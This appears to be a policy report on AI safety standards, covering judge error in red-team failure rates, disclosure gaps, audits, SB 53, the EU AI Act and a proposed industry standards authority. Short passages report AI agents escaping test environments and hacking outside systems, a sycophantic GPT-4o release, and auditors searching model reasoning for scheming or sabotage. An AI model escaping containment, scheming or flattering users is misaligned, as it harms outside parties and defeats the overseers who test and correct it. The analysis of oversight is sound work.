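| Harmless answers flagged by mistake | 80 | 150 |
| Reported failure rate | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Using the same judge for both systems and reporting its overall accuracy does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make more errors on one system than on the other. Researchers found that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request can also produce rambling answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes.

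A company can correct for these errors if people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system. Rearranging the formula shows that the true rate is (reported rate − F) / (T − F). For System A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50 per cent, and the result for System B is the same.

The correction is less reliable for very safe systems. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but flags 2 per cent of harmless answers. The company would report a failure rate of about 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers would be harmless. A small error in the estimate of F would then matter more than a real difference between two products. In such cases, people should check all the flagged answers, and some of the unflagged ones to see what the judge missed.

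Most of the examples from Chouldechova and colleagues involve older models and jailbreaks, but the arithmetic applies to any test of this kind. Red teaming is still useful despite their criticism, because a tester who finds one way to extract a neighbour's rent account has found a fault to fix, whatever the success rate. The rate matters only when somebody wants to compare products or set a pass mark, as an industry standard would.

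Requiring every company to use the same prompts, number of attempts and judge would solve much of the problem, but companies could then train their models on the test. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A standards body would therefore have to keep some of its prompts secret and replace them regularly.

### What companies keep secret

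Outsiders often can't compare two companies' procedures, because neither publishes enough detail. Wan and colleagues recorded what companies had disclosed about their flagship models as of May 2025, and found that they were much more open about what their models could do than about whether their safeguards worked.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
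| The risks considered during development | 9 |
| Measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| Thresholds for acceptable and unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk tests done before release, with results published at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

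Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones were stricter. But companies did become less willing to take part. Thirty per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. Microsoft was among those that declined, so it has no score.

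The scores also depend on effort. Companies could respond to a draft, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average after they did. The index doesn't measure safety, since a company earns the same point for publishing a bad test result as a good one.

Companies withhold information partly to avoid helping attackers and competitors. Wan and colleagues add that publishing a model's risks may make it easier for people harmed by the model to sue the company.

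The index also gives some evidence that companies could disclose more than they do. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now publish this information, partly because the researchers asked. Anthropic and Google are among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. IBM scored 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM may have less to lose from disclosure, since the model it described was fairly small and cost about $10 million, but commercial pressure alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

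A standard could separate the information outsiders need for comparison from the details that would help an attacker. Companies could publish their thresholds, the number of trials and attempts, and the failure rates, but share successful prompts and filter designs only with people who have agreed to keep them confidential. SAFECode's members already share their methods in a similar way.

### Competition law

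AI companies that agree on common safety rules are also competitors, so they have to be careful about what else they agree on. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for some that benefit consumers. Neither law bars companies from writing standards together.

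Some kinds of cooperation carry little risk. If security staff at Google and Microsoft exchange descriptions of a new prompt injection attack, both companies' customers benefit, and neither company learns the other's prices. Exchanging launch dates would be riskier, because each company could use them to decide how hard it needs to compete.

The hardest case is a promise by several companies not to release a model until it passes a shared test. Such a promise might prevent a serious accident, but it would also keep products off the market, as a cartel might. A cautious lawyer could advise against it even if a court would have allowed it.

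Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will not normally restrict competition if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, companies can use the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. Voluntary compliance limits what a safety standard can achieve, because a company can ignore the standard and still release a dangerous model. A government can solve this problem by making the standard compulsory, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

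### Slow standards and fast releases

The British and American agencies' 2023 guidelines took more than two years to become the European standard EN 304 223. In the meantime, AI agents became ordinary products, and developers adopted the Model Context Protocol, which did not exist when the guidelines came out. NIST finished its AI profile for secure software development in about nine months, but that is still much longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first announcement that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" and the model's release.

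Even researchers who do not need a consensus have trouble keeping up with new models. Wan and colleagues took about a year to produce their index. They assessed OpenAI on its o3 model, which GPT-5 had replaced by the time they published the results.

Consensus takes time partly because companies need to find out whether a requirement works for products unlike their own, and people outside the industry need to read the drafts and raise objections. A standards body that skipped these steps would probably spread one company's mistakes across the industry.

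AIUC-1 names its versions after quarters of the year, and its frequent updates help it keep up with new kinds of agents. But a company with ten employees may not be able to study a new version every three months, and a customer has to check which version a supplier's certificate refers to.

A standard can keep up with new attacks more easily if experts maintain its list of attacks and test prompts separately from its lasting requirements, such as independent approval of each release. Test results should also expire, so that a company can't rely on a pass from before the latest attacks.

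### Rules that suit large companies

Large companies have the most experience with AI security, and a standard written without them might be unworkable. They can also afford to send staff to meetings for years, which a ten-person company cannot. Even if everyone acts in good faith, they may write the standard as if every company had a legal department.

A fixed cost is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Suppose an annual independent assessment costs $50,000. That is 5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year, but 0.00005 per cent for one that earns $100 billion. A large company might therefore support an expensive requirement that does little for safety, because it puts smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

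The US Supreme Court dealt with an extreme case of companies influencing a standard in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). A fire safety association was considering whether its widely used model code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing around electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit arranged for 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court ruled that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust liability.

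Influence over AI standards is likely to be less obvious. For example, a developer that sells access to its models may argue for strict rules on published weights. Such rules would hurt its competitors, but they might also be justified, because nobody can recall published weights. A standards body therefore has to look at the evidence for each rule, whatever the developer's motive.

It should also estimate what each rule would cost a ten-person company, publish the names and employers of the people who voted, and pay for small companies and consumer groups to attend. Any industry-run authority would need similar protections. If the largest companies fund these measures, they may gain another source of influence.

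### When a checklist replaces judgement

A checklist is useful because people forget things, especially shortly before a launch. It also lets a small company learn from other companies' mistakes. But a company that answers all 320 of the Cloud Security Alliance's questions truthfully can still release a harmful product, because the people who wrote the questions could not foresee every use. A longer list would have stopped the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, only if somebody had already thought to include sycophancy.

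An industry-wide checklist could make such mistakes more common. If customers and insurers accept a completed list as proof of safety, a company has little reason to pay for further investigation. Reviewers may also prefer questions with numerical answers, because these are easier to compare. But some of the most valuable red teaming produces no number. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers often use red teaming to discover problems nobody knew to look for.

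The housing tool could pass every test for leaks and prompt injection and still be dangerous. If a tenant reports a smell of gas at midnight and the tool promises a reply within two working days, someone could die. A reviewer who has worked in housing would probably think of this risk, while a security specialist might not.

A standard could allow for that kind of knowledge by ending its checklist with an open question about what else could go wrong. Someone who knows the people affected should answer it, and the person who decides on the release should be able to refuse it based on that answer alone. The standards body could collect the answers and add the most common ones to the next version of the checklist.

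## Who could check that companies follow a common standard?

A company that promises to follow a standard may break its promise when a launch is close. Suppose a developer has published a rule that it will test every new model's hacking ability before release, but a week before one launch it skips half of the tests to save time and tells nobody. A useful checker would have to notice this, be willing to object, and have some leverage over the company.

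| Checker | What it inspects | Independence | What it can do about the skipped tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | The company's controls, decisions and, with enough access, its models | Employees or contractors who report to the board | Tell the board |
| Certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI | An outside firm that the company pays | Demand a correction or withdraw the certificate |
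| California's attorney general | Whether a large developer publishes its safety rules and follows them | A public official | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| European Commission | Company documents and the models themselves | A public authority | Fine the company or restrict the model's sale in the EU |
| The planned industry authority | Probably tests, incident reports and outside auditors | Three of the companies it would oversee are founding it | Undefined |

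Most of these checks are meant for the largest developers. The ten-person company with a tool for tenants could hire an auditor or apply for a certificate, but the planned authority and California's main rules would not cover it.

### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors examine how well a company controls its risks. They report to the board of directors, so the managers they examine cannot easily hide their findings. Banks and listed companies have long employed them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers of the most capable models could do the same.

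A reviewer decides whether a release is safe enough. An internal auditor would ask whether the reviewers followed the company's rules and whether the rules work. The proposal covers audits at three levels:

- Model: do the tests for dangerous abilities give accurate results, and do the filters stop determined attackers?
- System: do access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in daily use?
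- Governance: who makes the decisions, who can overrule them, and do safety concerns reach the board?

Model audits examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and their findings go out of date quickly. Governance audits cost less and their findings last longer, but they can miss bad controls when the paperwork is good. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling rules, but it left a known flaw unpatched and attackers exploited it. Similarly, an auditor who checked only the signatures on a release might never notice that tests had been skipped.

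#### Tests of the evidence

Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest ways to test a company's records against what it did:

| Record | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Look for documented cases in which it stopped or substantially changed a decision |
| Board and committee minutes | Find out whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent |
| Limits on acceptable risk | Compare them with the company's actual releases |
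| Model weights | Confirm that the version it tested is the version it released |
| Full red-team reports | Check that repairs address the cause of a failure and not just the testers' exact prompts |
| Incident reports | Check that each incident led to a suitable change in the model, the safeguards or the rules |

An auditor can check whether a company uses its framework by looking for decisions that the framework changed. OpenAI, for example, could point to its restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. If a company has released 20 models and its framework has never affected one, the company may not be using it. But a low count can have innocent reasons, and a company that knows about the test could stage a trivial change to pass it. The auditor should therefore also pick some releases at random and follow the evidence for each from the first test to the sign-off.

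The search through the minutes could have exposed the decision to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o only if somebody had written down the testers' doubts. An auditor who interviews the testers is more likely to learn of those doubts.

Comparing the weights is much simpler. The auditor calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for both the tested model and the released one. If the hashes differ, the company has released something other than what it tested. This check involves no judgement, so a common standard could easily require it.

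#### Access and timing

Auditors need logs, incident records and interviews to find out what a company does, because its policies show only what it intends to do. For some questions, they also need access to the model itself, which creates a risk that someone could steal the weights through an auditor's account. Gomez and colleagues suggest isolated rooms without an internet connection, recorded sessions, and access that expires. OpenAI used a version of this approach when it gave the research group Apollo Research limited access, for a fixed period, to the hidden reasoning of two models so that Apollo could look for scheming.

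A company's own employees can check compliance without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may know less about the technology and may hope to sell the company other services. The proposal favours combining the two, with a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. METR worked in roughly this way when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its own models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the most sensitive evidence itself, which protects secrets but could let a false answer through.

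Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. According to Gomez and colleagues, frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company would release about three between annual audits. The researchers recommend annual audits for slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, and faster or automated checks for the rest. But even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a rapid review that began on the day of the warning would have finished after the release.

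Internal auditors cannot stop a release. They can tell the board that tests were skipped, but if the board wants to launch anyway, the public may never find out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside rating of AI companies, recommended an independent audit at Google DeepMind and found it unclear who there could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. Even if an audit documented that problem, the company's leaders would have to fix it.

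The proposal is only a design, and its evidence comes from banks and other industries. A trial at one AI developer would show more about whether it works, especially if the auditors did not know in advance which releases had gone badly.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, a company must decide which activities the certificate will cover, assess their risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, and choose suitable controls. It must also run internal audits and correct the faults it finds. An outside firm then examines documents, interviews staff and reviews a sample of records. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter check every year.

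An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a company's management system and does not mean that any product is safe. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for an image filter and no number of attacks that an email assistant must withstand. Suppose one company accepts a tool that fails once in 10,000 uses and another accepts one that fails once in 100. Both can hold the certificate if they assessed the risk, followed their own procedures and recorded the decision.

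An examiner could discover that the hacking tests were skipped if the company's procedures required them and the examiner's sample included that release. The company would then have to correct the fault or risk losing its certificate. But a company can have one cloud service certified and leave out its research laboratory, so a customer should check what the certificate covers before relying on it.

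The company pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the company happy. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers partly for this reason. Even so, a certificate is useful to a small company because it gives customers, such as housing associations, some evidence that they could not afford to collect themselves. Those customers still need test results for the actual product.

### California: publish the rules and follow them

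California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As passed, the law requires them to:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their weights, and make sure that staff follow the framework
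- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns

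SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Under the law, each developer sets its own thresholds and tests, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. Skipping the hacking tests, which had only broken a promise, would be a violation that the attorney general can take to court. So would making materially misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework.

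However, it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise. A court could easily decide whether a company ran the ten tests it had listed, but it would struggle to decide whether OpenAI had followed its rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Under a law of this kind, lawyers may therefore want to remove the precise commitments that outsiders find most useful.

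*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence. Public bodies then check their claims. The aim is partly to collect evidence for better laws later, since legislators may choose the wrong rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait.

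A year after SB 53 passed, the means of checking compliance were less developed than the rules. California still had to decide questions such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The law does not require an outside audit, so officials will often depend on a company's own reports or on an employee who speaks up. In the example, an engineer who knew about the skipped tests would probably be the attorney general's best source.

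The study's discussion of the law's approach is sympathetic. It lists one contributor as now working at Anthropic, an adviser at OpenAI, and another contributor at the Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are hard to avoid when few people understand frontier AI, but they would make it difficult to staff any checking body with people who have no ties to the companies.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer. Suppose that skipping the tests brings a launch forward by a week, which is worth $50 million to the company, and that officials have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $500 million (50 million / 0.1) to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may worry the company more than the fine would. New York and Illinois have created similar frameworks, so a company that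 hides a breach may have to answer to several states.

### The European Union: inspect and fine

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A 2025 code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it promise to write and follow a safety framework and to send the Commission a report on each model.

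The code's eighth commitment also requires a company to decide who will assure the board, or an equivalent body, that its risk management is adequate. Gomez and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to show how internal auditors could do this, but the code lets companies choose another arrangement.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signing gives companies a clearer way to comply and gives the Commission documents it can compare.

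Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as TNW reported that month. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fine would be $3 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $300 million, more than the $50 million gain from the early launch. The Commission may, however, impose much less than the maximum.

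Its first major test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to TNW, the Commission had asked both companies in the autumn how they contain and test their models. The reported plan does not mean the Commission has found that either company broke the law.

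The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. If the lawyers are right, the authority with the strongest powers cannot use those powers on tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in, even though the victim was outside the company.

### From pledges to an industry authority

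Companies have also made joint promises that nobody enforces. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with six countries. Google and Meta did not sign. TNW reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could skip half of its hacking tests and say that outside testing had not been appropriate.

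The Information reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to set up a standards body without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The model for such a checking body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private nonprofit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and monitors markets for manipulation.

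#### How the plan lost its government backing

The original plan, proposed by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis in July 2026, was for a federally overseen body to test AI models. Under his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret from the companies, and it could also coordinate a slowdown.

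Other industry leaders liked much of this. About a month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that the government regulate AI as it does aviation, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release.

The companies also had a practical reason to want clear rules. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made changes at the government's request before releasing Sol. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop in response to complaints about such improvised decisions. The new regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which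 supervises FINRA.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly called President Trump about the proposed regulator. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. A draft executive order then stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting for Wallstreetcn, attributes this to objections from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

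Responding to calls for an industry-wide slowdown, Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months but Rejects Calls for Industrywide AI Slowdown*, 2026). Meta's delay of Muse, its AI agent, partly supports his view. But these incentives work best when customers notice a fault and can leave. They protect people who never chose the product less, such as the owners of a system that someone else's agent breaks into.

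#### What the authority would do

The authority would have four main tasks, according to 李:

- support outside tests of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to take part in the first round.

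If each of the three founders released a major model every 110 days, the authority would handle about ten models a year, a manageable number compared with Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. But it would never see most of the products people use. A badly built tool for tenants would be outside its remit, even if the model inside it had passed every test.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that broke the rules, because reports on the planned authority don't define its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The authority could publicly report the breach or expel the company, and members could agree by contract to pay fines. Expulsion might hurt the company if large customers or insurers insisted on membership. Otherwise the company could leave and keep selling its models.

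#### Why FINRA is different

A broker cannot easily ignore FINRA, because the Securities Exchange Act requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA can fine or suspend brokers, or bar them from working for any member firm. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a broker who still disagrees can go to a federal court.

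An AI authority founded by three companies would have none of this backing. To give it similar powers, Congress would probably have to pass a law that requires developers to join and puts a public agency in charge of the authority. That agency would not have to be the SEC, because Congress has also created comparable arrangements for futures trading and for the reliability of the electricity grid. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) is therefore wrong to describe the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators in this way.

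Such a law could still face a constitutional challenge, because American courts limit how much power the government may hand to private organisations. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on this question by a law professor, who also argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models. Legislators would therefore need private experts to assess the models, and public officials who know enough to evaluate those experts' work.

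#### Can the industry police itself?

Supporters of an industry body mainly argue that it could get staff and computing power that a government agency cannot afford, which is why Hassabis expects companies to provide most of the money. An industry body could also change its tests within months, while a law may take years. It may also have more political support than a more powerful regulator, which would be no use if nobody in power were willing to create it. Kahn reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who usually opposes regulation, preferred an industry body to direct government control.

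Critics object to companies funding the body that checks them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit this conflict by giving public representatives a majority on its board.

The people under discussion for the AI authority include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as a possible leader and Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser. Both are well known, but Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to 李. Some of them had not yet heard from the working group.

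FINRA's mixed record shows that legal powers are not enough if the people who hold them are reluctant to act. A former head of enforcement there has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA gained the power to mark high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not use the label in the first year. Kahn writes that a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits identified at least 13 brokers that it thought deserved the label.

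Companies outside the group fear that its founders will use safety rules against them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs limits but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Both Cohere and those competitors have an obvious interest in the outcome.

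In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Of the reported tasks, accrediting auditors and creating a common form for incident reports fit this role best. Companies lose little by agreeing to them, and officials in California or Brussels could use the results. A body that depends on a developer's fees would find it much harder to hold back that developer's profitable model.

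The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment, while nobody in the AI industry pays for writing the definition of a safe or properly tested model. This would remove one source of influence, but the testers would still need access to the models, which companies currently grant one release at a time under confidentiality agreements. The testers would also become a target for spies, since they could see unreleased models from every major laboratory.

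Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fortune that he understood the practical case for starting with volunteers, but he wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they are "effective and robust", but he gives no date or measure of success. Since experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, a company that preferred a voluntary system could keep saying for years that the tests were not ready.
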